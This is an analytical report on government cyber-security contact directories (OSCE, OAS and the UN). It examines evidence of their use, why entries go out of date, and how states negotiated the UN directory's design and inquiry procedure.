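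Spain and Israel are not members of the OAS, and Microsoft is a company, so Costa Rica would not have found any of them in the directory. The United States is a member, but Costa Rica could also have reached it through its embassy or existing police contacts.

The OAS may have contributed more through its technical network. With CSIRTAmericas, it helped Costa Rica's response team install a platform for sharing malware information, according to SECURITYMADEIN.LU's *OAS Promotes Information Exchange on Cyber Threats through the Implementation of MISP*. Such a platform can pass on technical traces automatically, without a political contact having to forward them.

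The OAS inquiry procedure was also poorly suited to this attack. A state using it contacts the state where the activity originates, but the most useful government to question about a Russian gang was Russia, which is not an OAS member. Costa Rica could have asked another member to examine a server that Conti was using there, but no account mentions such a request. The United States tried to pressure the gang publicly by offering $10 million for information about its leaders.

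### Who tells these stories

Nearly all the accounts of use come from governments that want more states to adopt contact directories. The Czech, German and Latin American examples appeared in papers by the Confidence Builders, a group of states from several regions that promoted confidence-building measures at the United Nations. The group's *Statement of the cross-regional group of states to advance confidence-building measures (CBMs)* (2023) names 13 members, including Germany, Chile and the Netherlands, and lists the Czech Republic as an observer. Germany and the Netherlands also help pay for the OSCE network. Kazakhstan was not in the group, but it promotes another OSCE measure jointly with Canada and gave its account in a debate about launching the UN directory.

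Others then repeated the examples. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) recommended the group's 2024 paper in its *EU Statement*, and Pleil uses the paper as a source. All the versions of the Czech case may go back to the same few pages, so its appearance in several places doesn't mean that several people have checked it.

There is little reason to think the published cases were invented, since dozens of governments would know if Germany had never sent its messages. The bigger problem is that failures are less likely to be published, because a government gains nothing from announcing that its contact ignored a request or that a phone number no longer worked. The published cases therefore cannot show how often attempts to use a contact succeed.

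The examples published by the Confidence Builders give a rough idea of the best that the directories had achieved by 2024. The group had good reason to publish its strongest examples and could ask its own contacts for them. If a member had known of a case in which a call prevented a public accusation, and had been free to describe it, the group would surely have included it. Instead, it offered general warnings and an attack in which the directory's role is unclear.

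On a web page from about 2020, the OSCE said that a measure counts as implemented only if a state actively uses it, but its example of contacts working together in an incident described what might happen "in the future". In 2024 an official said that members used the network "to share information and provide mutual assistance", the OSCE reported. That description matches the known cases well, and it does not mention calming disputes.

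Nadja Douglas, a researcher, takes a more positive view. On a podcast from SWP, a Berlin research institute, she called it "quite stunning" that most OSCE members still carry out confidence-building measures, and she singled out the contact network as one that can reduce the risk of escalation through misunderstanding. But a state can carry out that measure, CBM 8, by naming a contact and keeping the entry up to date, without ever calling anyone.

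### Has a contact ever calmed a dispute between rivals?

No public case shows a state using a regional contact to ask a suspected state to explain itself. The Czech and German messages warned other states but did not ask a suspect for an explanation. Kazakhstan made a request to another state, but it has not said that it suspected that state. The help Costa Rica is known to have received came from friendly governments and companies.

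Some of the most dangerous disputes are between states that share no regional directory. In 2022 Albania suffered an attack that it and the United States blamed on Iran. Iran belongs to neither the OSCE nor the OAS and shared no regional directory with Albania, and the UN directory did not yet exist. The FBI sent specialists to Albania, as it did to Costa Rica. At the session where Kazakhstan described its request, Albania's delegate said that hard times show who one's real friends are, and thanked the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Israel for their support.

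Russia and its Western rivals share a regional contact list. In the OSCE's *Joint statement on malicious activities conducted by the Russian Federation* (2024), Germany accused Russia in front of the organisation's foreign ministers, on behalf of 42 of the 57 members, including Ukraine and the United States. Those governments may have questioned Russian contacts privately beforehand and received no satisfactory answer. It is at least as likely that they saw no point in asking because they were already sure who was responsible.

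Regional contacts may have succeeded in cases that never became public, so the lack of a public success is only limited evidence against them. Suppose that one government came close to accusing a neighbour, and a call revealed that criminals had hijacked the neighbour's server. To publicise the call, the first government would have to admit that it had nearly blamed the wrong country, and the second that it had lost control of a server. Both would probably prefer to say nothing, and outsiders would have less to notice if the call had worked well.

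Still, secrecy is not evidence that such calls take place. The cases suggest only that some governments with workable relations find the contacts useful for warnings and requests. In its communication checks, the OSCE Secretariat could ask how many messages each contact had sent or received since the last check, how many went unanswered, and whether any concerned a suspected attack by another member. Publishing the totals would reveal more than the cases do without exposing anyone.

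## Why entries go out of date: a study of ten directories

Governments rarely publicise calls that went unanswered, so the people who know most about why contacts fail are probably the officials who maintain the lists. Dominioni interviewed some of them for a 2023 study published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They most often reported out-of-date entries, in which the person listed no longer holds the job or the number or address no longer works.

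### Ten directories, ten interviews

Three of the directories in the study deal with cyber security between states: those of the OSCE and the OAS, and one that links Japan with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Cybercrime investigators use another three, which belong to INTERPOL, the G7 and the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. The other four come from disarmament and support the Arms Trade Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and a UN programme on small arms.

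Dominioni read the public material on the directories, then held ten structured interviews with experts and practitioners between March and June 2022. The results are largely anonymous to protect what the interviewees disclosed. For example, the study reports that four of the ten directories circulate as a document by email, but does not name them. Dominioni did not assess how effective the directories were.

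From most to least common, the reported problems were outdated details, states without the capacity to set up a contact, contacts who do not respond, poor domestic management, security worries about online platforms, and suspicious updates. With only ten interviews, one or two different answers might have changed the order. The ranking also reflects what secretariats can see. They notice when their own reminders bounce, but may never hear that one member tried to call another and failed. Dominioni found that secretariats often have no data on whether members use the directory.

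### How a correct entry becomes a wrong one

In a typical case, an entry might go out of date when the listed official is promoted to another department. The personnel office updates its own records, but nobody there is responsible for telling a secretariat in Vienna or New York. The departing official knows about the entry but is busy with the move, and the successor may not learn that the directory exists until a foreign government mentions it.

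Most secretariats accept changes at any time and send reminders. But a reminder sent to the listed address won't reach officials who have left, and theirs are the entries that need correcting. Dominioni therefore recommends sending scheduled reminders to an address other than the contact's own.

Directories that circulate by email have a further weakness, because old copies stay in inboxes after the secretariat has corrected the list. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that includes many states from outside South-East Asia, circulates its directory this way. Pleil reports that the forum checks, updates and recirculates the list at each twice-yearly meeting of a study group. An official searching an inbox in a hurry could still open last year's version.

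### How quickly a list decays: an illustration

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real directory. Suppose that officials stay in post for three years on average, and that a newcomer is as likely to leave next month as a veteran. If every entry is correct today, the share still correct after *t* years is e^(−t/3). After one year that is about 72 per cent, so about 28 per cent of entries are out of date just before a yearly correction.

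The average over the whole period is lower because the list starts out accurate. If the secretariat corrects all entries every *T* years, the average stale share is 1 − (3/T)(1 − e^(−T/3)). This is about 15 per cent with yearly corrections and 8 per cent with corrections every six months. Under a thirty-day rule like the OSCE's, an entry is wrong for at most 30 days in roughly every 1,095, or just under 3 per cent of the time.

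The UN directory held nearly 300 contacts in February 2025, according to Digital Watch. In a list of 300, those shares would mean about 45, 24 and 8 stale entries.

These results assume that states follow the rules. If only half of them kept the thirty-day rule and the rest waited for a yearly update, the average share of stale entries would rise to about 9 per cent. If each yearly round of reminders missed three in ten stale entries, the missed ones would pile up, and the average would be about 24 per cent instead of 15.

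Real departures also tend to come in batches. If a third of the listed diplomats change posts every August and the secretariat corrects its list each January, a third of the entries will be wrong for five months. Moving the correction to September would cut this to one month without requiring more frequent corrections.

A state is easier to reach if it names two contacts in separate offices. If the two leave their posts independently, both entries will be out of date at once only about 3 per cent of the time, even if the list is corrected just once a year. A diplomat is a poor substitute for a technician during an incident, but either one can find out who replaced the other.

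### States with nobody to name

Dominioni divides the lack of capacity into two problems. Some states lack the money or technical skills to set up a contact, and others lack the political will, especially where cyber security is a low priority. In a small foreign ministry, one desk officer may cover disarmament, cyber security and several UN committees. As a point of contact, that officer would also have to answer strangers at short notice, so the ministry may prefer not to name anyone.

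This problem has persisted. UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory*, a notice for an event held alongside the UN negotiations, reported that more than 100 countries had joined the UN directory since its launch but many had yet to name a contact, possibly because they lacked awareness or capacity.

Dominioni proposes technical help, such as connecting a contact to the right channels and databases, and events that explain why confidence-building measures matter. Technical help should work for a government that wants to take part but cannot. A government that does not care may respond to encouragement by submitting a name and forgetting about it, which adds an entry to the list without adding a working contact. A ministry that can hardly spare anyone for the role is also unlikely to have someone free to report changes.

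### Contacts who are there but do not help

An official can hold the listed job, have a working address and still not reply. The message may look like spam, or the official may need approval from several departments before answering a foreign government. Dominioni treats long silences as a systemic problem because they make the directory less useful to everyone. A government that twice gets no reply will probably try the embassy next time. The contact then receives fewer messages and has less practice handling them.

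The interviewees thought regular ping tests and other exercises might keep contacts responsive. Six of the ten secretariats were responsible for exercises or checks.

One of the two main forms of poor management at home was the lack of a handover policy. In some ministries, what officials knew about the role was lost when they left. The directory may list the successor's correct name and number, but the successor may not have the password, know whom to call in the national response team or know about an exchange with a neighbouring state last spring. The United Nations encourages contacts to keep a record of all the information they exchange, which would give a successor somewhere to start.

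In other cases the contact was a junior official or worked in a low-ranking agency. In quiet months the role mostly consists of confirming details and replying to tests, so a busy director in a ministry can easily see it as paperwork and pass it to an assistant. During an incident, the assistant has to persuade people several grades higher to come to the phone.

Dominioni suggests that the document establishing a directory should describe what a contact is expected to do domestically, and possibly in which languages. None of the ten directories specified where in a government the contact should sit. States want to make that choice themselves, but they could still agree that a contact must be able to reach a decision-maker within, for example, two hours.

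### An office or a person

Naming an office instead of a person avoids many of the problems caused by staff turnover. A shared mailbox keeps its address when people leave, and a duty phone passes from one shift to the next. Dominioni recommends naming an entity for this reason, and because an individual may be ill or on holiday. States that answered a UNIDIR survey slightly preferred general email addresses to personal ones.

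An urgent message to a mailbox shared by eight people can sit unanswered among newsletters because each person assumes that another has replied. Nobody notices the problem because the address still works. A duty phone is better in an emergency, provided that the ministry pays someone to carry it at weekends.

Personal details are still useful, because officials trust a caller more readily if they have met. If an entry listed both a duty number for reaching the state and the name of whoever currently runs the office, only the name, which is less important, would go out of date when that official left.

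Some directories give each official a personal login, while others issue each state one password that its offices can share. A shared password keeps working when staff change, but officials who leave can still use it unless someone changes it.

### What a ping test detects

Ping tests are the main tool for finding stale entries. The draft UN rules that Gafoor (2023) circulated that February set no time limit for replies and no procedure for when a contact did not reply. The version that states agreed later that year added both. If a contact does not confirm receipt in time, UNODA is to make every effort to reach the state's authorities and encourage them to update their information. This follow-up is needed to correct the entry, because the test only shows that something is wrong.

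A test works well on dead addresses and poorly on most other faults:

| Condition of the entry | Response to a test email | Consequence in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry has deleted the mailbox | The message bounces | The caller knows at once to try elsewhere |
| The official has left, but the mailbox still exists | Silence | The caller waits without knowing whether anyone has read the message |
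| The official has changed jobs and kept the same address | Confirmation | The message reaches someone who no longer handles the subject |
| The contact is too junior to act | Confirmation | The contact can only pass the message upwards |
| The email address works, but the telephone number is wrong | Confirmation | A call at night fails |
| An impostor supplied the address | Confirmation | The impostor receives the caller's information |

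An outdated entry is easiest to overlook when the official has changed jobs. Officials often keep the same government email address when they move, so a diplomat who now works on fisheries can confirm receipt of a test message within five minutes out of politeness, and the secretariat will record a success. It could catch this by asking contacts to confirm that they still hold the role and to name a deputy.

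Authority is harder to test. A secretariat could ask the contact to get a short reply from a senior official within the time limit, which would show whether the contact can reach senior officials quickly enough. The ASEAN Regional Forum has moved in this direction. Pleil reports that its directory entries include each contact's seniority, that the most senior officials are reserved for matters of regional security, and that in 2024 the Forum announced plans to extend ping tests to those officials.

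### Security worries and false updates

Dominioni's interviewees also said that some states hesitated to put their details on an online platform. An attacker could steal the list, change it or take it offline when governments need it most. A ministry's security staff may object to publishing incident handlers' direct numbers, even on a restricted site, because the list would help anyone planning to deceive those handlers. Other users found the platforms awkward and stopped visiting, so they are less likely to correct their own entries.

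Six of the ten directories were online, and nine were closed to the public. Dominioni recommends hosting a directory in a protected section of an existing institutional website, with agreed security standards. Some secretariats had asked their members to comment on a draft of the platform before building it.

Suspicious updates were the least common problem, but a single one could do more harm than many stale entries. Dominioni uses the term for changes that arrive from an unknown email address, or from a person or office that does not usually handle the directory. Most are probably genuine, but a newly appointed official and an impostor would both write from an address that the secretariat has never seen.

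In a hypothetical case, an intelligence service plans to attack State A through servers in State B. A month before the attack, it writes to the secretariat posing as State B's cyber agency and gives a new email address and telephone number, which the secretariat enters without checking. State A later discovers the attack and writes to the listed contact. It includes as much information as possible about the incident, as the United Nations inquiry procedure recommends, so the attacker learns which of its intrusions State A has found.

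The attacker can also reply to State A, perhaps promising to investigate in order to gain time, or sending a hostile refusal that makes State B look guilty. Under the same procedure, the two sides then agree on a channel and on the agencies that will handle the incident, so the attacker could move the exchange to an account it controls. State B would not know about any of this. State A would have a wrong answer that appears official, whereas a stale entry would have left it with no answer.

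Dominioni does not report that anyone has done this. The recommended defence is to check each suspicious change with the foreign ministry, the state's permanent mission to the organisation or another relevant authority. The secretariat needs to use contact details it already held, because the check is worthless if the telephone number comes from the suspicious message.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, officials must pass a check before they can submit a nomination. The convention's support unit, BWC ISU, instructs them to register and wait for its confirmation. They then receive a validation link by email and can submit a nomination after logging in. The link shows that the person controls the mailbox, but an impostor might too, so much depends on how carefully the unit checks the registration. At the United Nations, states request their logins through their permanent missions in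 New York, so applicants must go through diplomats whom UNODA can easily identify.

The old entry stays in the directory while the secretariat waits for a ministry to confirm the new one. The secretariat could instead show both for a few days and mark the new one as unconfirmed. Notifying the old address of the change would also help, since a contact who had not left would presumably object.

### Two people with other duties

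On average, two people in each secretariat worked on the directory, usually as part of a wider job. A few secretariats hired temporary staff, such as consultants, for a complete update. Six of the ten directories relied on the organisation's general budget. Four had a dedicated budget, which in three cases came from voluntary contributions.

Two people may be enough for routine corrections. With 300 contacts who stay for three years on average, a secretariat would receive about 100 changes a year, or two a week. But nine of the ten secretariats also organised meetings, and six provided training or other help to build capacity. Workload also peaks after a ping test. The test takes minutes to send to 300 addresses, but for each contact who doesn't reply, staff have to find someone else in that government who can explain why, which could take weeks if 50 contacts fail.

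### Evidence since 2023

No organisation appears to have published a count of stale entries since Dominioni's study. According to Digital Watch, Thailand said at the United Nations in December 2024 that it looked forward to ping tests and simulations that would keep the directory accurate and up to date. UNODA also sends states a yearly reminder. Pleil puts the response rate in the two UN tests of 2024 at 60 to 70 per cent, but does not separate dead addresses from contacts who ignored the message, or specify whether the rate counts states or individual contacts.

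UNODA invited nominations on 8 January 2024 and sent the first test that June, as Dominioni records in a 2026 chapter, so the oldest entries were about five months old. At the turnover assumed in the illustration, at most 13 per cent of them would have been out of date by then. Staff changes alone are therefore unlikely to explain why 30 to 40 per cent of contacts did not answer. Most of those contacts were probably still in their jobs, unless their details had been wrong from the start.

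## How states designed the UN directory, and the line between diplomats and technicians

States took a year to negotiate the directory, from an agreement in principle in July 2022 to a consensus text in July 2023 that set out the contacts' roles. UNODA sent the contacts its first ping test eleven months later, in June 2024. Nearly every government that spoke in the negotiations wanted a directory, but they disagreed about its purpose and about when a message should go to a diplomat and when to a technician.

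### From a principle to a text

In March 2022 the members of the OEWG broadly agreed that a directory should exist, but they differed widely on what its contacts should do, according to Digital Watch. Colombia wanted a 24-hour platform, and Ghana wanted a multilateral hotline for crises. Malaysia suggested adding police contacts. Russia wanted states to exchange the technical data needed to trace an attack jointly, so that false flags would not mislead them.

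Russia submitted a concept paper in July 2022. *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* presented the directory as a Russian initiative. At the same session, states agreed to create one and left the details for two sessions in 2023. A year later, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the adoption of the second intermediate report* (2023) called the directory the session's main achievement and again described it as Russia's initiative. That is partly fair, since Russia submitted its paper before states agreed. But government experts had recommended a directory in 2015, and the OSCE already had one. The claim mattered mostly because it gave Russia a reason to want the talks to succeed while its war in Ukraine was blocking progress on other subjects.

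States began debating the directory in detail at an informal meeting in December 2022, where several governments presented papers. Ambassador Gafoor, the chair, issued a first draft on 26 January 2023, heard comments on it at a virtual meeting on 15 February and circulated a revision on 28 February. States discussed the revision at the March session.

Observers were not hopeful. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that attended, found broad agreement on including both kinds of contact but not on the directory's scope, who should run it or the contacts' roles. It judged in *Stalemate or incremental progress* (2023) that states were unlikely to settle all this by July. *Striking the right balance*, a commentary from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, raised the possibility that the directory would become a bargaining chip for more contentious parts of the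 July package.

States settled the matter in July, in an annex to the group's yearly report. The session was tense, but CADE's *OEWG’s fifth substantive session* traces the main dispute to other parts of the report, where Russia and its partners objected to passages on human rights, humanitarian law and gender. Russia and the Western states both favoured a directory, so neither side could have gained much by threatening to block it.

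### The Russian paper and its main rival

Twelve states submitted the other prominent paper of December 2022: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Fiji, Germany, Israel, Mexico, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Uruguay. Most of the published cases of states using their contacts come from this cross-regional group's later papers. According to PIR Center, whose representative attended the meeting, under both papers UNODA would be in charge of the directory and states would be asked to nominate the contacts they had already named in regional directories.

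The two sides differed most over what the directory was for. Russia's December statement (2022) described a channel between the authorities that detect, prevent and respond to computer attacks. CADE reported that by July 2023 Russia wanted the directory to be the "centrepiece" of cooperation on such attacks, with contacts in constant touch about incidents of any size. The cross-regional group on CBMs had asked in February for the text to focus on interstate incidents relevant to international security. Switzerland, which was not in the group, took a similar view.

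Russia's version would give contacts regular practice, and a government would soon notice if a number it used every week stopped working. But the directory would also compete with the networks that response teams already run, and a serious message could get lost among routine ones. A narrower directory avoids both problems but is harder to use correctly, because a victim often cannot tell at first whether an incident matters for international security, and a contact who waits to find out may act too late.

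The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology firms, worried that the directory would duplicate networks technicians already had. Its *Statement for the informal, intersessional meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (2022) therefore recommended starting with diplomatic contacts. It also asked for clear roles, so that technical experts would not be put on a policy list, or the reverse. ICT4Peace's submission (2022) matches the statement almost word for word in places, so the two should count as one opinion. Both groups also wanted outside organisations to have access to the directory, but states kept access to themselves.

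Russia saw no need for additional funds, while the group thought that UNODA would need more. Russia's view makes sense for a plain list of names, but the group also wanted testing, following up with contacts who fail the tests, and training new ones, all of which take staff time.

Russia was also warier of regional models. Its delegate said that some regional experience was negative and that not all of it would work globally, and objected above all to "politicized mechanisms of groundless attribution". Yet the Russian paper seems to have borrowed a rule from the OSCE, of which Russia is a member. According to Iran's *Functional equivalence as an essential element for effective functioning of POCs* (2022), the Russian paper requires states to update their details every year and report changes within thirty days. OSCE CBM 8 sets the same deadlines. Russia therefore probably objected to how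 regional bodies handle accusations, not to how they keep their contact lists.

The group relied more on tests. By 2023 it had fifteen sponsors. Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals* describes a paper from that year in which they proposed ping tests twice a year, voluntary exchanges of information during incidents, tabletop exercises and virtual meetings. Only diplomats would take part in the first exercise and the first meeting, and technical contacts would join the second of each.

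| Question | Russia | Cross-regional group | Agreed text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | All, whatever their size | Those relevant to international security | "Urgent or significant" ones, without excluding others |
| Money | No additional funds | More funding for UNODA | New tasks for UNODA and no budget |
| Regional networks | Learn from them selectively | Build on those of the OSCE, OAS and ASEAN | States that share a regional directory may use either one |
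| Keeping entries current | Yearly updates, and changes within 30 days | Ping tests twice a year | Ping tests every six months, and updates at any time |

States adopted much of the group's programme without the funding for it. They also dropped the thirty-day deadline, so UNODA depends on ping tests and reminders to learn when an official has left.

The group had also wanted the directory to start work only once 50 states had joined, and to be open only to states that shared their own details. The agreed July text includes neither condition. It calls for a start "as quickly as possible" and grants access to any state that wishes to participate. It does not define participation, so it does not clearly exclude a government that wants to read the list without sharing its own details.

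### What Iran, India and Singapore wanted

Iran described technology and training for poorer states as a prerequisite for setting up the directory. In its paper, it argued that contacts must be equally effective in developing and developed countries, a standard it called functional equivalence, and that many governments could not meet this standard without such help. It also proposed an action plan for 2023 to 2025.

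Iran had identified a real problem, since a technical contact who cannot inspect a server can acknowledge a request but do little about it. But waiting until all countries were equally capable could have delayed the directory indefinitely, and a contact with few tools can still pass on a warning. Iran conceded that the need was greatest at the technical level. A diplomat mostly needs a telephone and access to superiors, so Iran's argument supports the companies' advice to begin with diplomats.

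States chose to open the directory and build the skills to use it at the same time. The July text includes an assistance plan with an online tutorial, a UN paper on the skills contacts need, courses based on that paper and a simulation exercise. All of it is voluntary, and the directory can open without it.

Iran also wanted any state that notified another of an attack to attach the relevant evidence, such as network addresses and details of the malware. This would discourage baseless accusations but also early calls, because the notifying state may have very little evidence in the first hours. Under the agreed procedure, that state should simply provide as much information as possible.

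India wanted UNODA to host the directory on a specialised portal, and in July 2023 proposed including the directory in a larger UN portal for cyber cooperation that it had suggested earlier. India also wanted to let states name several technical contacts. This would suit a country where one agency protects government networks and another protects the power grid, but a foreign caller would have to guess which to try. States postponed the decision on the larger portal and chose a protected UNODA website for the directory.

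Singapore wanted the UN Secretariat to run exercises and training and to coordinate help for states that needed it. The July text partly adopts this approach, but it assigns the simulation to the chair, who was Singapore's ambassador, and leaves much of the training to volunteers.

### Russia's routing diagram

Under the Russian paper, the diplomatic contact would arrange consultations and deal with political issues, while the technical contact would share data on threats and incidents and provide technical help. Few states objected to that division. Russia's national centre for computer incidents presented a more contentious idea on a slide at the December meeting. According to PIR Center, a request sent through the directory would go to the technical contact only if there was no tension between the two states.

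Suppose a power company in State A is losing control of its substations, and the hostile traffic comes from a server in State B. If the two governments get on well, State A's request for help goes to State B's response team, which can start looking for the server. If they are at odds, the request presumably goes to State B's foreign ministry, which has to decide whether to involve the team.

States have good reasons to make a diplomat the first contact. After a cyberattack, State A wants to know whether State B ordered it, and no technician has the authority to answer that. If a technician in State B writes that a server "looks clean", they may mean only that a first scan found nothing, but ministers in State A may read it as an official denial. The server's logs may also reveal how State B protects its networks, so whether to show them to a rival is a political decision. If diplomats make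 these choices, technicians are not responsible for them.

But following the diagram slows communication in the cases where speed matters most. Suppose each handover between offices takes two hours. A direct request from State A's response team reaches State B's team in two hours. If it has to pass through both foreign ministries, it takes six, and the answer takes another six to return by the same route. The attacker could spend those hours moving to other servers or deleting the logs.

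It is also unclear who would judge whether there is tension. Two governments may see their relationship differently, and a state that suddenly insists on diplomats sends a signal. A serious incident is itself likely to cause tension, so an attack on a power grid would almost automatically go to the diplomats. The technicians would deal directly with each other only about matters unlikely to cause a dispute.

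Response teams also depend on staying out of politics. A team is more likely to help a counterpart in an unfriendly country if both treat malware as a shared technical problem. If a state's foreign ministry starts and stops that cooperation as political relations change, other teams have less reason to regard the state's technicians as neutral.

This neutrality is hard to achieve in full. A paper from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened discussion forum, notes that a response team may belong to the military, a regulator or an anti-terrorism organisation. Whoever funds the team also has some say over what it does. A state that receives a request from a team inside a rival's armed forces has some reason to pass it to a diplomat.

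Technicians can also reach each other outside the directory. UNIDIR's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) notes that national teams often gain international recognition by taking part in networks such as FIRST, the global Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Two teams that know each other from such a network could keep talking whatever the directory's rules were, if their governments allowed it. The diagram would have done the most harm to states whose technicians had no such ties, which were also the states with the most to gain from a global directory.

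The diagram also fits poorly with Russia's own principles. The same paper said that contacts should preserve political neutrality and stay in touch regardless of the international situation. Using diplomats could be defended as a way to keep the line open in bad times and so protect the technicians' neutrality. But the technical data that Russia wanted states to use against false flags would still take the slow route between rivals, who are the most likely to be deceived by a false flag.

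Estonia (2023) took nearly the opposite position in March. It wanted the main goal to be timely and practical exchange of information, and opposed strict policies on how contacts should communicate, including additional protocols and templates. Estonia's approach is faster when both officials are experienced, but a template would probably help an inexperienced contact who receives a foreign government's message at night.

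The best argument for the Russian diagram applies much more to questions about intentions than to requests to examine a server. State A can ask State B's foreign ministry about its intentions at the same time as State A's technicians ask for a server to be examined.

### What 41 governments told UNIDIR

While states negotiated, Dominioni surveyed them for the UNIDIR study published in 2023. The questionnaire went to every mission in New York in August 2022 and stayed open until 10 March 2023. Of the 41 states that answered, 31 wanted the directory to contain both diplomatic and technical contacts, and 24 opposed making nomination mandatory. Most also favoured giving the secretariat dedicated staff and a specific budget, which was closer to the cross-regional group's position than to Russia's.

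Support for both types could not be taken for granted. Five of the ten existing directories in the same study had only technical contacts, usually because they served a specialised treaty or organisation. A directory meant to prevent conflict also needs diplomats, because its users have to discuss intentions.

The survey also asked which tasks each type should perform, and respondents could choose several:

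| Task | States choosing it for diplomatic contacts | States choosing it for technical contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information with other contacts and the secretariat | 36 | 27 |
| Helping other states with operational, technical or legal matters | 14 | 29 |
| Coordinating agencies at home | 26 | 27 |
| Sending scheduled reports to the secretariat | 25 | 17 |

The clearest difference is in assistance, which twice as many states assigned to technicians as to diplomats. About the same number of states gave each contact the job of coordinating domestic agencies during an incident, which gives an official a strong claim to lead the response.

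Only about a fifth of the UN's members answered, presumably the more interested ones. Western states were the largest regional group among them, with 16. The results reflect fairly well what engaged governments wanted, but they are a poor guide to the views of states that had not yet thought about the subject.

### How the text changed between February and July

The February draft, by Gafoor (2023), allowed states to name both diplomatic and technical contacts but did not describe their roles. A later version added a paragraph distinguishing the two. Bangladesh's Permanent Mission to the UN called the distinction very helpful and asked what kinds of data the contacts would share and how states would keep it secure.

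The agreed UN text keeps that paragraph, under which diplomatic and technical contacts are each to communicate with their own counterparts in other states. A diplomatic contact may approach a counterpart to prevent misunderstandings and reduce tensions, and may bring the incident to the attention of higher-level officials. A technical contact may ask for or provide information and assistance, and may exchange lessons and good practice between incidents. The text encourages each state's two contacts to coordinate. All these functions are suggestions, which each state can adapt to its own laws and policies.

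The paragraph applies whether or not the states are on good terms, so Russia's diagram was dropped. A state can try both the diplomatic and technical contacts from the start, which also improves its chance of reaching someone. If each contact had a two-in-three chance of answering in time, independently of the other, a state that could try only one would get an answer 67 per cent of the time, while a state that tried both would get at least one answer 1 − (1/3)² of the time, or about 89 per cent.

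Several smaller changes relate to the dispute over purpose. In Gafoor's January draft, one purpose was to share information and help states manage incidents. The February version replaced this with communication during "urgent or significant" incidents, which is closer to a diplomatic crisis line. The July text contains both, and it refers to communication "including" in such incidents, which leaves room for the everyday use Russia wanted. The opening paragraph now places the directory in the context of international peace and security, as the cross-regional group would have wanted.

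The directory's relationship with response teams also changed. In February it was meant to complement their networks without duplicating them. In July it was meant to take those networks into account and "be complemented by" their work, which makes the directory the main structure and the networks the supplement. This fits the Russian idea of a centrepiece, but the practical difference is probably small, because nobody can make response teams use the directory instead of their own channels.

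The February draft based the directory on "political neutrality", a phrase Russia had promoted. Estonia asked Gafoor to delete the passage because the UN Charter contains no separate principle of that name. The July text calls the directory "voluntary, practical and neutral in nature", and also mentions respect for sovereignty, the peaceful settlement of disputes and non-intervention. It doesn't define "neutral", so each side can interpret the word as it likes. It also leaves out Russia's proposal to exempt contacts from sanctions.

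### Confidentiality

The directory stores contact details but no messages, so a hacker who broke into the website would get a list of officials without their correspondence. Contacts are to exchange confidential information through channels they agree on, including secure ones where appropriate.

Contacts should keep what they exchange confidential and pass it to third parties only by mutual consent. The wording on consent changed from "will" in February to "should" in July, which weakened an already voluntary promise. The rule makes a nervous government more willing to hand over logs. It may also cause difficulty in an emergency, because a state that took it literally would need the other government's permission before showing the logs to the company that runs the affected network or to an ally with better specialists.

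Global Partners Digital asked in March what would count as sensitive information and which data protection laws would apply. The July text doesn't settle either question, but lists the proper handling of information among the subjects for further discussion. Confidentiality also makes the directory harder to evaluate, since two governments that used it successfully would each need the other's consent to describe what they exchanged.

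### How an inquiry works

An appendix sets out an optional procedure for a state that wants information about an incident. The calling contact:

1. telephones or emails the relevant contact, and gives a name and affiliation;
2. describes the incident in as much detail as possible;
3. asks for further information, leaves contact details and indicates how urgent the matter is;
4. proposes a channel for the rest of the exchange and names the agency that will handle this incident.

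The recipient should answer immediately if possible. Otherwise, they say they will look into the matter and, where appropriate, estimate how long this will take. The sender and recipient then agree on a channel, and the recipient names an agency to handle the incident.

The procedure closely resembles the 2019 OAS procedure but leaves out two useful steps. In the OAS version, the caller announces that the inquiry is being made under an agreed measure, and the person receiving it is advised to consult colleagues and companies before answering. The main text does repeat the UN experts' assurances about what a notice and an acknowledgement do not imply.

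The caller describes the incident in the second step but doesn't propose a channel until the fourth, so the most sensitive details may travel by ordinary email before anyone has discussed security. A careful contact could instead begin by saying only that there is an urgent matter and suggesting a secure line.

Standard templates might help with this, and the agreed text allows contacts to use them if they wish, but states did not write one until later.

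### No deadline and no designated lead

The agreed text leaves replies to each state's discretion and sets no deadline for them. The 48-hour limit applies only to ping tests. The recipient of an inquiry may estimate when it will answer, but there is no consequence for missing that estimate.

A stricter rule would have been hard to negotiate. States that regard all cyber norms as voluntary were unlikely to accept a duty to answer accusations at short notice, and a small ministry could not promise to have someone on duty at all hours. But acknowledging a message is much easier than answering it, so states could have asked contacts to confirm receipt of an urgent inquiry within, say, six hours, and left the substance of any reply to each government.

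The text also does not define what makes an incident urgent or significant. The caller decides how urgent the matter is, and the recipient can disagree.

The rule that diplomats talk to diplomats and technicians to technicians works only if both states have named both kinds of contact, which they need to do only "where possible". If State A has listed only its foreign ministry and State B only its response team, neither contact has a counterpart. State A's diplomat would presumably write to State B's technicians anyway, and the technicians might be unsure whether they were allowed to reply. The cross-regional group had foreseen that some states would begin with one contact and add the second later, but the text contains no guidance for the meantime.

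Having four contacts does not settle who takes charge, which is the question behind the Russian diagram. Iran had proposed, following an ASEAN model, that each country choose its contact for each incident based on the technical details and possible consequences. The inquiry procedure is similar in that each side names an agency to handle the case. This lets a government hand a criminal matter to its technicians and a suspected military operation to its diplomats.

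However, the two governments may choose differently. State A might treat the failing substations as a technical emergency and name its response team, while State B might see the request as an accusation and name its foreign ministry. State A's engineers would then be asking for server logs from an official instructed to discuss responsibility. The text has no rule for resolving this mismatch, so the two sides would have to resolve it during the incident.

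## The UN directory in operation: nominations, ping tests and a simulation

An official who wants to use the UN directory logs in to UNODA's password-protected website and looks up the other state. The entry lists an office, a telephone number, an email address and the contact's working languages. The portal does not carry messages, so the official calls or emails the contact outside it. The official therefore cannot see whether anyone has opened an email, and UNODA learns of an exchange only if one of the governments mentions it. Once a year UNODA reminds states to check their entries.

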